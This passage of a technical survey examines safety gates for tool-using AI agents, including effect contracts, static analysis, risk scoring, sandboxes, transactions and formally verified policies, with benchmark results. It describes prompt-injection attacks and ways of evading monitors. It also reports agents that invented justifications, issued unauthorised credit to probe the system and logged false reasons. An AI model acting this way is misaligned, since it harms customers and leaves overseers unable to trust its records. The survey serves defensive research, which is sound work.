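3. After the tool has run, ContractGuard compares the output with the declared effects and discards anything undeclared.

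The main test used 100 simulated tools, eight of them high-risk, and a simulated agent that obeys every planted instruction. A program tried all 256 combinations of contract changes in the researchers' model against each high-risk tool. With only the first two checks, it found a successful attack on seven of the eight tools; the task legitimately allowed the eighth. With all three checks, it found none, and ContractGuard removed no honest tools. The search had also shown that an attacker could bypass an earlier version by keeping a trusted signature and deleting the permission requirement.

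Iyer and Babu then replaced the simulated agent with six real language models. Without ContractGuard, they tried the forged summary tool attack 24 times on each model, across different tools and wordings, and it succeeded every time. With all three checks, it never succeeded.

An exhaustive search is stronger evidence than a sample of attacks, but it covers only the model, in which a tool can do harm only by adding false facts to the agent's record. Real tools act on the world directly, and the third check comes after they have run. If a tool with a harmless contract secretly sends an email, ContractGuard can discard the undeclared result so that no later decision relies on it, but it can't recall the email. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their check doesn't prevent the first irreversible effect, and they recommend adding a control that acts earlier, such as a dry run, a transaction, a sandbox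 or human confirmation.

The reference copy is another point of failure. If an attacker replaces it, ContractGuard will reset every contract to the attacker's version. A signature shows who approved a contract, but it doesn't show that the contract is true. If the payment tool's developers forgot the bank's 2-euro fee, their signed contract would pass the first two checks, and the gate could allow a payment that breaks the cap. It is safer for the tool to enforce its own contract, for instance by cancelling any payment whose fee exceeds the declared limit.

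### Static analysis of scripts

An agent that writes or downloads scripts can do far more than a fixed list of tools allows. *Static analysis* derives a program's possible effects from its text, without running it.

Shell scripts are hard to analyse because they work mostly by running other programs. A precise definition of the shell language, such as the one in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019), can specify how the shell inserts the value of `BUILD_DIR`. But `rm` performs the deletion, so the analysis also needs a contract for `rm` and for every other program the script may start.

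*Caruca* (2025) points out that Shseer, an existing analyser for shell scripts, depends on complete contracts of this kind. For example, `rm` without options succeeds only if the name it receives refers to an ordinary file. With `-rf`, it also succeeds if the name refers to a folder or to nothing. Caruca obtains such contracts by running commands, recording their requests to the operating system and comparing the files before and after. These contracts may omit an effect that no run triggered, so they can't support a claim of soundness on their own.

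Another analyser, ABash, is based on abstract interpretation, the theory many such tools use to summarise program behaviour soundly. According to *ShellFuzzer* (2024), ABash found bugs in open-source scripts but guarantees neither soundness nor completeness, because the shell language is highly dynamic.

#### Effect sets for agent skills

Metere, whose preprint comes from his own consultancy, claims that his analysis of agent skills is sound. The analysis computes a set of effects for each script, each with a type and a summary of what it applies to. For example, a Python command that opens a file for writing adds an irreversible write with a summary of the possible paths, and a web request adds network access with a pattern for the possible hosts. If the script starts another program, the analysis reports "any effect", unless it has analysed that program too.

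Let E(p) be the effects that a script p can really have, Ê(p) the effects that the analysis reports, and D the effects that the skill's author has declared. The aim is to establish

E(p) ⊆ Ê(p) ⊆ D

If the analysis is sound, the effects it finds include every effect the script can have. Before the skill loads, a computer checks that the skill declares all the effects found, which is a simple comparison. If it does, the script can't have an undeclared effect.

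In Metere's example, a skill downloads pages from one website and summarises them. Its author has declared access to that website and permission to read a cache folder. The analysis finds that the script also writes to the cache, so the operator must declare the write or change the script.

Metere's soundness theorem has only a proof sketch, and it depends on a correct rule for every construct that can produce an effect. His software falls short of the method in the theorem. It searches scripts for text patterns and reports "any effect" when it recognises code that builds and runs further code. But a pattern that looks for `eval`, the Python function that runs text as code, won't find it in a script that assembles the name from two halves. The software passes 53 tests of its components, but Metere reports no trial on a collection of real skills.

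An error here could do serious harm, because once a skill reaches the highest verification level, the agent's software stops asking a person to approve the irreversible actions that the skill has declared.

#### CARE, a risk score for shell commands

A gate can also estimate how dangerous a command looks instead of bounding its effects. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, take this approach for single shell commands and don't claim soundness. Their gate, published in July 2026, works in three stages:

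1. *Canonicalisation* rewrites the command in a standard form. It unwraps commands that call a second shell, undoes quoting tricks and decodes some disguised text, all without running anything.
2. *Attribution* scores four aspects of the command from 0 to 1: the type of program, the paths it touches, its similarity to 139 known risky patterns, and its structure.
3. *Resolution* passes borderline commands to a language model, unless the evidence from the second stage is already strong enough to block them.

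The total score is

0.3 × program + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15, blocks one that scores 0.35 or more, and leaves those in between to a language model. In one example, an agent copies finished build files to another computer. The program scores 0.40 and the pattern 0.75, which gives a total of 0.345. This is just below the blocking threshold, and the language model correctly allows the command.

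The main test contained 549 commands. The 220 dangerous ones came mostly from collections for testing security software, and the 329 safe ones mostly from a public set of everyday commands. Liu and colleagues tuned the gate on 1,313 other commands and never put commands built from the same template in both sets, so that the gate couldn't score well by matching near-copies of commands it was tuned on.

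| Gate | Dangerous commands blocked | Safe commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| CARE | 75.9% | 0.9% |
| CARE without the language model | 75.9% | 1.8% |
| The same language model judging every command | 67.3% | 11.3% |
| Granite Guardian, a general safety model from IBM | 82.3% | 45.9% |

CARE called the language model on only 23 of the 549 commands, which kept the average delay to 2.3 milliseconds. It still missed 53 of the 220 dangerous commands. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also block more safe commands. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 in the version without the language model, the gate blocked 96.8% of dangerous commands and 23.1% of safe ones.

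Results were worse on unfamiliar material. On three other collections, CARE blocked between 8% and 13% of safe commands. In another test, a language model wrote 600 commands for attack tasks, which were run in an isolated environment. Without a gate, 74.8% ran successfully. CARE reduced this to 52.5%, while CARE without its language model reduced it to 37.3%. The same model wrote the attacks and judged the borderline cases, which may explain why it let so many through.

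CARE is far from an over-approximation, as its treatment of unfamiliar programs shows. A program missing from its list scores 0.35. If nothing else about the command looks risky, its total score is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, so CARE allows it. A sound gate would have to assume that the unknown program could do anything. CARE also scores each command in isolation, so it has no record of the change if an earlier command has emptied `BUILD_DIR`.

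Liu and colleagues say their gate, CARE, partially reduces risk, and they recommend using it with a sandbox. They estimate that if 100 of 10,000 commands were dangerous, CARE would catch about 76 of them, miss 24, and also block about 90 safe commands.

### The effect set of the deletion command

For `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*`, a sound analysis must consider every value that the variable could have. If V is the set of these values, the command may delete any file in

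⋃ files(v), taken over all v in V

where files(v) contains everything that the command deletes when the variable has the value v. A single bad value is enough to put almost the whole file system into this set.

A common precaution is to write `"${BUILD_DIR:?}"/*` instead, which makes the shell stop with an error if the variable is empty or unset. How much this narrows the effect set depends on what else the analysis can establish.

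| What the analysis can establish | What the command might delete |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the variable | Almost any file the account may delete |
| The value is `/srv/shop/build` or empty | Almost any file the account may delete |
| The same, and the shell stops if the value is empty | Only the contents of the build folder |
| Only that the shell stops if the value is empty | Almost any file the account may delete, since the value could be `/` |
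| The script stops unless the value is exactly `/srv/shop/build` | Only the contents of the build folder |
| Nothing about the variable, but the command can change only the build folder | Only the contents of the build folder |

The guard against an empty value prevents the most likely accident, but it still allows `/` or the path of the production files. Requiring the value to match one fixed path is much stronger, because it rules out every other path.

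Even then, the analysis has to check that `/srv/shop/build` is a real folder. If it is a link to another folder, the command would delete that folder's contents instead.

### Sandboxes and narrow permissions

The last row of the table needs no analysis of the command at all. A sandbox changes what the command is able to do, so that a crude prediction becomes true. Let W be everything that a program inside the sandbox can change. Then, for any program a,

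Post(s, a) ⊆ {t : t is the same as s outside W}

if nothing else changes the state in the meantime. "Any effect" has become "any effect on W". If no possible change to W is unsafe, the gate can allow every program, including one that an attacker has written.

Suppose the operator makes the file system read-only except for the build folder. If the variable is empty, `rm` still tries to delete everything, but the operating system blocks deletions outside the build folder, so the developers lose only files they can regenerate. The gate can therefore allow the command without determining the variable's value.

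Whether W is harmless depends on what uses it. If an automatic job publishes the build folder every hour, an empty folder takes the shop's website offline. The job's behaviour then belongs in the successor set, even though the job runs outside the sandbox. The operator could make the job refuse an empty folder, or forbid the command after all.

File restrictions also don't limit requests to other computers. A read-only file system would not have stopped the call that deleted PocketOS's database, but the call would have failed if its access token had lacked permission to delete databases. For an agent with network access, W has to include everything the agent could change on other systems using its own tokens or any token in the files it can read.

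The false blocks come from tasks that need more than W. For instance, a build that has to install a missing system library will fail partway through. The operator can widen the sandbox for that task, but the gate must then check a larger set of outcomes. If the operator routinely grants full access to avoid such failures, the sandbox no longer provides a useful bound.

### Dry runs

A dry run shows what an action would do without carrying it out. Some programs have a preview mode. For example, `rsync`, which copies files between computers, can list the files it would transfer. `rm` has no preview mode, but a gate can have the shell print the names that `"$BUILD_DIR"/*` expands to. For other actions, the gate can run the command on an isolated copy of the system.

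Either way, the result is an under-approximation because it describes only one execution from one state. Suppose the gate previews the deletion in its own shell, where `BUILD_DIR` has the right value, and the preview lists 212 build files. If the agent's shell starts without the variable, the real command will try to delete everything.

The gate can avoid this mismatch by approving the result of the preview instead of the command. It takes the 212 names and deletes exactly those files, so the shell never looks up the variable again. The effects are much easier to bound because the list of files is fixed. A name might still come to refer to a different file before the deletion, so the gate also has to guard against stale state.

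The code that prints a preview may differ from the code that does the work, so a bug in either can make the preview wrong. Actions that depend on outside services are harder to preview. Suppose a script uploads a backup and deletes the local copy once the storage service confirms the upload. If the dry run contacts the real service, it has a real effect, but if it uses a simulated reply, the outcome depends on which reply the developer chose.

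### Transactions and staged commits

A transaction lets the gate check an action's actual result instead of a prediction, so the gate doesn't block an action because of outcomes that never happen. The action runs, but its changes stay provisional until the gate has checked the resulting state t. The gate *commits* the changes, which makes them permanent, only if t is outside the unsafe set or, when some states are traps, inside the safe region. Otherwise, it *rolls them back*, which discards them.

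Running an update provisionally is a standard database feature. If the office assistant proposes a complicated update to the company's ledger, the gate can check the result without analyzing the update itself. It runs the update provisionally, adds up the payments now scheduled for today, and commits only if they total no more than 1,000 euros.

Two simultaneous transactions can defeat this check. Suppose the ledger shows 850 euros and two agents each schedule a payment of 150 euros at once. Each transaction counts only the 850 euros and its own payment, which makes exactly 1,000, so the gate commits both and the total reaches 1,150. Many databases permit this under their default settings. The strictest setting, *serialisable isolation*, ensures that the result is one the transactions could have produced by running one after the other. In either order, the second transaction would bring the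 total to 1,150 and fail the check, so the database can't let both commit.

For files, the operator can use a *snapshot*, a provisional version of the file system that records only the changes. The deletion command runs on the snapshot, and the gate checks which files are missing. It applies the deletions to the real system if the list contains only build files, and discards the snapshot if the list contains `/etc`. Software teams do something similar when an agent edits code on a separate branch, which they merge into the main version only after a review.

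The method works only for systems that take part in the transaction. If an agent sends an email during a transaction, a rollback can erase the company's record of the email, but the recipient still has the email. The gate therefore has to keep the email from leaving before the commit. One solution is an *outbox*, a database table where the agent's tool writes the message. A separate program sends it after the commit. Before the commit, the gate can inspect the exact recipient, text and attachments.

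An outbox doesn't help if the agent needs a reply before it can continue, because the gate must then release the message before the transaction ends. The gate can't undo the effect once the message is sent, so it has to rely on prediction again. Some outside services offer their own staging. With many card payments, for example, the seller reserves the money first and collects it later, and can cancel in between. A gate can inspect the reserved amount during that interval.

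### How the methods compare

The row for static analysis in this table describes a sound analysis. A risk score such as CARE's offers no such guarantee.

| Method | Assumptions | Guarantee | Typical false blocks | Unknown effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect contracts | Every contract is true, and no attacker has changed it | The prediction covers everything a listed tool can do | Calls whose declared worst case could never happen in the current state | The gate refuses tools without a contract |
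| Static analysis | The analysis has a correct rule for every construct and program in the script | The script has no effects beyond those reported | Scripts with a dangerous step that can never run | The analysis reports "any effect", and the gate blocks the script |
| Sandbox and narrow permissions | The program can't escape, and the list of what it can change is complete | Nothing outside the permitted area changes | Tasks that need access to something outside the area | They can occur, but only inside the area |
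| Dry run | The copy or preview matches the real system | The outcome shown is possible | Few, if the copy is faithful | The gate misses any that the run doesn't show |
| Transaction | All effects stay provisional, and other transactions can't interfere | The gate checks the real result before it becomes permanent | Tasks that need an outside reply before the commit | The gate sees them in the result, unless they reach an outside system |

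Bounds from different methods can reinforce one another. If P₁ and P₂ both contain every real outcome, so does their overlap:

Post(s, a) ⊆ P₁ ∩ P₂

For example, an analysis may show that a script deletes only files whose names end in `.tmp` but fail to determine which folders it searches. If a sandbox confines the script to `/srv/shop`, the gate can combine the two limits and conclude that the script deletes only `.tmp` files in that folder.

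A gate can block an action because of what a dry run shows, but it can't use those results to narrow a sound prediction. Keeping only the predicted outcomes that the run showed would discard any others that could really happen.

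## How well do gates with formal policies perform in tests?

A gate needs a bound on what each call can do, an enforceable rule, and facts that the agent can't falsify. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate that combines these parts and tests it on two benchmarks. Policy authors write the gate's rules in Lean 4, a language for both programs and mathematical proofs. The preprint contains a proved theorem and test results, which support different claims.

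### How LeanGuard decides

In the preprint's example, a customer of an online shop asks for an exchange. The agent reads a tool output containing a planted note that the customer has already approved the charge. Without a gate, the agent bills the price difference to an attacker's gift card and never asks the customer. LeanGuard blocks the call because the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange and the card isn't on the account.

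These facts come from an *adapter*, a trusted program written for the application, which derives them from the shop's own database before each decision. Nothing the agent writes counts as evidence, and neither does text in a tool's output. A customer's confirmation can be used only once, for one exact call with its arguments and the current version of the data, so approval for one exchange can't cover a different exchange or a repeat of the same one.

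LeanGuard also keeps a history of earlier calls. It records each allowed call before the tool runs. If the outcome remains unknown, LeanGuard keeps the record and still counts what the call used toward any limit. In the earlier example of the 250-euro payment that timed out, the gate would count the money as spent.

A policy consists of three kinds of rules. A *permit* places an action in an authorised class, a *requirement* adds a condition such as the customer's confirmation, and a *forbid* rules an action out altogether. The gate combines them as follows:

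allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every applicable requirement holds) ∧ (no applicable forbid holds) ∧ (no check ends in an error)

A broad permit therefore can't override an unmet requirement, and a call without a permit fails by default.

Many rules depend on the past, so the policy language has three operators for it:

- *Previous* means that a property held at the preceding relevant event.
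- *Once* means that a matching event happened at some earlier point.
- *Since* means that a condition has held continuously from some earlier event until now.

A policy author can restrict each operator to a time window and to events that share a person, a conversation or a resource. Without such a restriction, an agent could satisfy the rule "read an order before changing it" by reading someone else's order.

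The last condition in the formula covers missing evidence. Suppose a rule allows a cancellation only if the order has not been shipped, and the database returns no shipping status. A carelessly written program might treat the missing status as "not shipped" and allow the cancellation. LeanGuard treats missing or malformed data as an error, and any error blocks the call.

### What the theorem proves

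Sankar and colleagues define the meaning of their policies in LeanLTL, separately from the program that evaluates them. LeanLTL is a Lean library for linear temporal logic, a standard logic for statements about the order of events. A context is a proposed call together with the adapter's evidence and the history. They prove that for every policy and every context, if LeanGuard allows the call, the context satisfies the policy as defined in LeanLTL.

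Lean checks the proof when an operator builds the policy, so the gate doesn't have to prove anything while the agent waits. The theorem rules out a whole class of bugs in the evaluator, such as a time window that includes one event too many. It leaves four matters to other people and programs:

- The adapter must report the state of the system truthfully.
- Every call with consequences must pass through the gate.
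- Someone must correctly turn a free-form conversation into a record of consent.
- The policy must forbid what the company actually wants to forbid.

If the adapter lists an order as pending after it has left the warehouse, the gate may allow a cancellation that the company's rules prohibit, even though the theorem still holds.

The theorem guarantees that an allowed call meets the written conditions at the moment of the decision, but it doesn't cover successor sets. Whether those conditions keep the system out of the unsafe set depends on how well their author understood the tools.

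### Tests with simulated customers

τ²-bench is a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company, each with a written policy. Sankar and colleagues turned the parts of these policies that a check on tool calls can enforce into 45 Lean rules for 43 tools. They then ran 278 tasks with each of five Qwen models, which range from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters. Every model attempted every task once without the gate, once with a gate that only reported that the call had not run, and once with a gate that explained its refusals. Each condition therefore had 1,390 runs.

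| Condition | Forbidden calls that ran and changed the state | Tasks completed | Runs flagged by a model acting as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | at least 33 | 72.7% | 9.7% |
| Gate with a bare refusal | 0 | 68.9% | 5.6% |
| Gate with feedback | 0 | 70.9% | 6.5% |

The 33 forbidden calls came from only 28 runs, so serious violations were rare even without a gate. In 17 of the calls, the agent had skipped an earlier step, such as identifying the customer, and 14 didn't fit the current state of the order or account. The true number of forbidden calls may be higher, because Sankar and colleagues could not check afterwards whether customers had consented.

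The zeros follow from the design, because LeanGuard runs only the calls its policy allows and the count of forbidden calls uses the same policy. A gate whose policy permitted everything would also score zero. The result confirms that the researchers connected the gate properly and that no blocked call ran, but it doesn't show whether the rules are good.

Sankar and colleagues used the largest Qwen model to judge which runs breached the benchmark's original policy, and it flagged about a third fewer runs with feedback than without a gate. The measure is rough because the judge was also one of the agents under test. When the researchers audited the 88 runs that it still flagged with feedback, they found that some flags were plainly mistaken. For example, the judge flagged 18 activations of roaming although the simulator had reported that the phone was abroad. Other flags exposed rules that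 the Lean policy lacked, such as a limit on the total amount of extra data a customer may receive. In a few cases the confirmation was wrong, including one approval that left out the customer's payment limit.

On average, the gate reduced task success only modestly. The drop from 72.7% to 70.9% with feedback could be chance (p = 0.21), but the drop to 68.9% with a bare refusal probably isn't (p = 0.007). With feedback, success fell by 7.9 percentage points in the shop but rose by about 2.5 points at the airline and the phone company. In a further test, one of the models ran four times on each task in the benchmark's official test set, and its success in the shop fell from 86.9% to 75.0%.

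Of the 1,702 calls that the gate stopped, 72 failed because of a fault in how the adapter handled prices, not because of the policy. When a gate blocks on every error, such faults cause false blocks.

### Tests under attack

DTap is a benchmark for attacks on agents. In a direct attack, the agent receives the harmful instruction as a request, and in an indirect one, the attacker hides it in material the agent reads. Sankar and colleagues wrote effect contracts for 199 tools in seven of the benchmark's fourteen domains. The gate allows a tool call only if the session holds a *grant* for every effect in the tool's contract. Each grant specifies the exact resource and operation. Publishing content or placing an order also requires an independent review and a fresh confirmation.

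| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeed | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeed | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The results in the last row stem from a decision to give the session permission to read the customer's records and public data but not to change anything. The gate therefore blocked bookings, trades and emails whether a customer or an attacker wanted them. In travel, finance and law, no direct attack or harmless task succeeded, so Sankar and colleagues describe the zero attack success rate in such domains as an upper bound on protection.

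Of the 1,918 harmless tasks that agents completed only without the gate, 992 were medical tasks in which the gate had refused to register the patient, and everything after that failed. Another 810 required a change that the session had no authority or approval to make. Outside the medical domain, the gate lowered the completion rate for harmless tasks from 60.2% to 24.3% and the success rate of direct attacks from 59.9% to 2.5%.

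In the phone company test, where legitimate work rarely requires changes, the gate cut the success rate of direct attacks from 55.1% to 2.4%, while the completion rate for harmless tasks stayed at about 75%. This is good evidence that the gate works for read-only assistants, but it doesn't show how the gate would perform with realistic write grants, when the customer and the attacker want the same kind of action.

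The gate stopped 5,792 calls because its contract could not determine what they would do. Almost half were general shell commands, and another 835 were market orders without a price. A gate that refuses every effect without a bound can therefore exclude a lot of ordinary work.

In the 289 attacks that still succeeded with the gate in place, the gate allowed no calls that changed anything. The harm was in the agent's replies, which a gate on tool calls doesn't examine. For example, the agent gave a false bill amount or asked for passport details under a pretext. The published rates leave out about 10% of the runs without the gate and 14% of those with it, mostly because the conversation became too long for the model or the benchmark's judge failed.

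### What happens after a refusal

After a refusal with no explanation, agents often try the same call again. One of the smaller models proposed 141 distinct actions that the gate refused, and it proposed them 271 times in total. When LeanGuard returned the names of the failed rules and a plain hint, such as advice to ask the customer to confirm, the total number of blocked calls on τ²-bench fell from 983 to 719.

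Feedback also helped agents find the permitted route. Agents given feedback later met the missing requirement and carried out the action in 9.1% of cases, compared with 5.5% after a bare refusal. Both figures are low, partly because many of the refused actions should never have happened. Agents that recovered this way completed the task about three times in four with or without feedback, so feedback helped by making recoveries more frequent.

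The largest model is an exception, since it completed fewer tasks with feedback (71.2%) than with a bare refusal (75.9%). Feedback probably didn't cause this. The model completed 43 tasks only in the bare-refusal condition, and for 35 of them, the gate refused nothing in the corresponding feedback run, so the model received no feedback. The simulated customers behaved differently from one run to the next.

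Instead of leaving the correction to the agent, software can search for one. Sankar and colleagues built a tool that takes a refused call with arguments x and looks for new arguments x′ such that

x′ preserves the user's intent, and the policy allows the call with x′

Suppose 60 units of an account's 100-unit budget are already spent, and the agent proposes to spend 70 more. If the task allows a smaller amount, the tool can return 40, with a proof that the policy permits it. The tool tries at most 32 candidates, so it may fail to find a correction even when one exists.

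The researchers applied the tool to 1,613 recorded refusals under the policy. Only 252 resulted from argument values, and the tool found a proved correction for 88 of those, usually in about two milliseconds. Most of these corrections redirected a refund to the original payment method. The remaining refusals concerned actions that the policy rules out or that required something no edit can supply, such as an earlier step or the customer's approval.

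No agent has yet received these corrections during a task, so their effect on task success is unknown. The proof is also limited. It shows that the policy allows the new call, but a person has to write the condition for preserving the user's intent.

### Gates that match the call and its history

Other gates, including AgentSpec and Progent, use less information. AgentSpec has a dedicated language for rules that specify a trigger, conditions and a response. Progent uses symbolic constraints on tool calls to limit an agent to the privileges its task needs. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) classifies both as languages for rules about the current call. Typical rules refuse transfers above a certain amount or limit the agent to a list of tools, and they consult at most a marker set earlier in the session. The paper adds that some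 of these systems can track a longer history if the rule's author writes enough custom code.

Sankar and colleagues also ran Progent on τ²-bench. Calls that break LeanGuard's rules took effect in 2.6% of runs with Progent and 2.0% of runs without any gate, a difference that could be chance. Agents with Progent completed 66.9% of tasks. This is weak evidence about Progent because a competitor's team ran the test and used its own policy as the standard, so the test measures how far the two gates' rules agree more than how safe either gate is.

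Kekatos and colleagues studied what richer rules about history can add. They didn't run any agents. Instead they took recorded runs from two public collections of attacks, AgentDojo and STAC, and checked them with MonPoly, an existing program that evaluates temporal rules over a stream of events. They wrote five general rules of the form

for every action a: if a is destructive, then someone has approved a at some earlier point

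with similar versions for payments, exports of data, changes to devices and the removal of protections.

| Recorded runs | Runs in which a rule fired |
|---|---|
| Successful attacks in AgentDojo (1,931) | 70.1% |
| Harmless runs in AgentDojo (123) | 29.3% |
| Attack chains in STAC (483) | 71.8% |

Kekatos and colleagues explain that AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals, so the condition about an earlier approval never holds and the rule amounts to "no destructive actions". A simple keyword list would have given the same verdicts, so the moderate success these rates suggest can't be credited to temporal rules. In the banking tasks, where customers often have good reasons to move money, the rules fired in 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

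The timing results are more encouraging. A rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, and at that call in another 17.7%. In both cases, a gate that checks calls before they run would have been in time to block the final harmful call, although a replay can't show what the agent would have tried next.

More specific rules were better at telling attacks from ordinary work. One kind checks where the recipient of a payment came from, for instance whether the agent had looked up that recipient earlier. But an attacker can write into the material such a rule relies on. A single planted line defeated a simple version of the check in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues then tied each value to the lookup that returned it, which stopped the evasion without reducing detection or adding false alarms. LeanGuard applies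 the same principle and does not accept text from tool outputs as evidence.

### MENTOR and unfinished duties

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate for workflows that a company describes in a manual. In the paper's example, an employee wants to travel from Toronto to Chicago. The manual requires the agent to check the distance before booking, prohibits flights under 500 km, and allows business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. Without a gate, agents often invented an urgent reason and tried to book business class, or never booked anything.

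The system translates the manual into formal rules, using temporal logic for the order of calls and separate constraints for their arguments. The rules track each route individually, so checking the distance to Chicago doesn't permit a booking to Montreal.

MENTOR computes a shield from the temporal rules by solving a game between the agent and its environment. It therefore also blocks calls that would make a later violation unavoidable. But the states in this game record only what the rules still require, not the company's accounts or files, so the gate can't detect a harmful effect that the manual doesn't cover.

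The game also tracks *open duties*, which are tasks the agent must still do. The booking is an open duty until the airline or railway confirms it, and MENTOR blocks the agent's final "done" call until then. This replaces a rule that a gate cannot enforce, by Ray's theorem ("eventually book the trip"), with a safety property ("do not finish before the trip is booked"). An agent could still loop forever without finishing, so the gate also suggests a call that would bring it closer to its goal.

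Anand and colleagues report testing MENTOR on three benchmarks that cover eight domains. According to the preprint, agents complied better with MENTOR than with the other guards tested, and small open models with the gate complied better than commercial models without one. However, the gate's decisions depend on a language model that translates the task and some tool outputs into formal events. If this model records an invented urgent reason as true, the formal check will rely on a false fact.

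The table compares the information on which each gate bases its decision.

| Gate | Policy language | What the check uses | Does it reason about the resulting state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Triggers, conditions and responses | The call, and at most a marker from earlier | No |
| Progent | Symbolic constraints on calls | The call, and at most a marker from earlier | No |
| MonPoly with five general rules | Temporal logic over events with data | The type of call and earlier approvals | No |
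| MENTOR | Temporal logic and constraints on arguments | The call, its history and a model's reading of tool outputs | Only about which rules the agent could still satisfy |
| LeanGuard on τ²-bench | Rules in Lean | The call, its history and the current database | Only through conditions that the author wrote |
| LeanGuard on DTap | Rules in Lean and effect contracts | The same, with declared effects and grants | Yes, as far as the contracts describe it |

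### An outside check on false blocks

Developers who test their own gate also choose the tasks and the standard. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent comparison, but it covers two gates that aren't in the table. *Tool-Guard* applies fixed checks, which the researchers wrote from a shop's policy, to the arguments of a call, the current database and earlier tool results. This makes it more similar to LeanGuard than the other gate, *Policy-Guard*, which uses a language model to read the policy and the conversation and then approve or block each call.

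The benchmark simulates customers who try to talk an agent into actions the policy forbids. They don't know the policy and adapt their story to the agent's answers. One customer wanted a refund as store credit, which the shop may issue only if an approval is on file. The agent, DeepSeek-V3.2, found no approval and refused twice. The customer then suggested the record might be out of date. The agent issued the credit to see whether the system would reject it. The system did not, and the agent concluded that the approval must have existed. A gate that looked for the approval in the database would have blocked the call.

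In another case, a customer asked for a replacement sofa without the required inspection. The agent, Mistral-Large-3, shipped one and gave "technician total-loss determination" as the reason, although no technician had visited. This false entry would pass any gate that only checks whether the call contains an acceptable reason.

The gates were tested across six models on a benchmark that pairs attacks with legitimate requests, so false blocks can be counted.

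| | No gate | Tool-Guard | Policy-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that led to a forbidden call or unauthorised change | 17.3% | 8.4% | 6.6% |
| Legitimate runs with at least one blocked call | – | 2.6% | 24.7% |
| Legitimate runs in which the gate never approved an authorised call | – | 0% | 8.1% |
| Runs with a blocked call that still ended in the correct state | – | 91.7% | 64.6% |

Tool-Guard made no false blocks in 1,242 legitimate runs. The few calls it stopped in those runs were all ones that the task did not authorise. But it missed about half of the violations, and some of these misses result from its design. In one scenario, the agent may send a password-reset link only to a contact that the customer can still use. The fixed checks pass because the address is on file, but only the conversation shows that the customer has lost access to that inbox.

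Policy-Guard reads the conversation and stopped somewhat more violations, but it also permanently blocked authorised calls in 101 legitimate runs, 100 of which failed. In one of them, the shop had already approved a refund, and the customer's profile contained the approval. The gate blocked the refund three times because it required separate proof that someone had reviewed the claim.

Neither gate helped agents finish the legitimate part of a request after resisting an attack. Agents failed to do this in about 22% of attack runs without a gate and about 23% with either gate. A gate can refuse a bad call, but an agent that has become suspicious of a customer may still withhold a service that the policy allows.

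The 91.7% for Tool-Guard is not comparable with the 9.1% for LeanGuard's feedback. For Tool-Guard, Hashemi Rad and colleagues count whole runs that end in the right state, and the simulated customers ask for the permitted alternative once their tricks have failed. For LeanGuard, Sankar and colleagues count individual actions that the agent later carried out legitimately.

### Where the policies come from

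All of these results depend on how the written policy was translated into formal rules. For LeanGuard, a language model drafted the rules, and the researchers reviewed and corrected them by hand before the experiment. Two of the rules were still stricter than the benchmark's policy, and they alone accounted for 164 blocked calls. Errors that make the rules too lenient are harder to notice. If a rule is missing, such as the limit on extra data, calls that would violate it aren't refused or counted as forbidden.

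MENTOR automates more of the work. One model translates the manual into formal rules, while another writes sample runs and labels each as compliant or not. A program reports every case where the rules and labels disagree, and the models revise one or the other until no conflicts remain or they reach a round limit. Anand and colleagues point out that agreement is evidence of consistency but doesn't prove that the rules capture the manual. Both models read the same text, so they may share a misunderstanding, and a requirement they both missed will produce no conflict.

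Small errors in linking rules to tools can matter as much as the rules. Kekatos and colleagues identified approvals by searching tool names for typical words, including "ack" for "acknowledge". Those letters also occur in "Slack", the name of a messaging service in the benchmark, so unrelated calls counted as approvals. After they corrected this and a similar error, detection in AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1%. One STAC attack still passed because the agent called a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" before deleting the data, and the monitor counted that call as an approval.

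A verified evaluator does not prevent such errors. Kekatos and colleagues repeated the STAC test with two further monitoring programs, one of which has a machine-checked proof of correctness. All three programs flagged the same 347 attack chains and missed the same 136. They agreed because they applied the same rules to the same events, so any mistake in either affected all three.

The tests suggest two ways to find these mistakes before an operator relies on a policy. Replaying recorded harmless runs through the gate reveals rules that are too strict, as the banking tasks did for the general rule about payments. To find missing rules, someone has to compare the calls the gate allowed with the original written policy. Sankar and colleagues did this for the runs their judge had flagged and found that their 45 rules had left out the limit on extra data.

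## What must hold outside the gate for its guarantee to survive?

A gate can decide every call correctly and still fail to protect the system. Suppose the office assistant's gate correctly applies the daily cap of 1,000 euros to every call it checks, but the assistant can also log in to the bank's website through a browser that the gate doesn't control. The assistant can then exceed the cap. In a single-author preprint from October 2026, Ferrando sets out four conditions under which a gate's decisions prevent bad effects.

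### Four conditions for prevention

Ferrando describes a run by its completed effects. Let u be the sequence of effects that have taken place so far, x the effect that the agent now proposes, and L the set of sequences that the policy permits. The policy must be a safety property, so every beginning of a permitted sequence is itself permitted, including the empty sequence. The conditions are:

1. Every effect passes through a gate that can hold it back (*complete mediation*).
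2. Decisions and effects happen one at a time, so the gate checks x against the sequence u that has really occurred.
3. The gate rejects x whenever the sequence ux, which is u followed by x, is not in L.
4. A rejection, or a failure of the gate, stops the effect.

If all four hold, the sequence of completed effects always stays in L. The sequence starts empty, and L contains the empty sequence. Suppose the sequence so far is u, which is in L, and the agent proposes x. If the gate blocks x, the sequence remains u. The gate releases x only if ux is in L, so the new sequence is also in L. By induction, the policy holds after every step.

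The argument has the same structure as the one-step soundness proof for predicted states, but three of its four conditions concern the software around the gate, and a developer can't establish those three by reading the gate's code.

### Effects that bypass the gate

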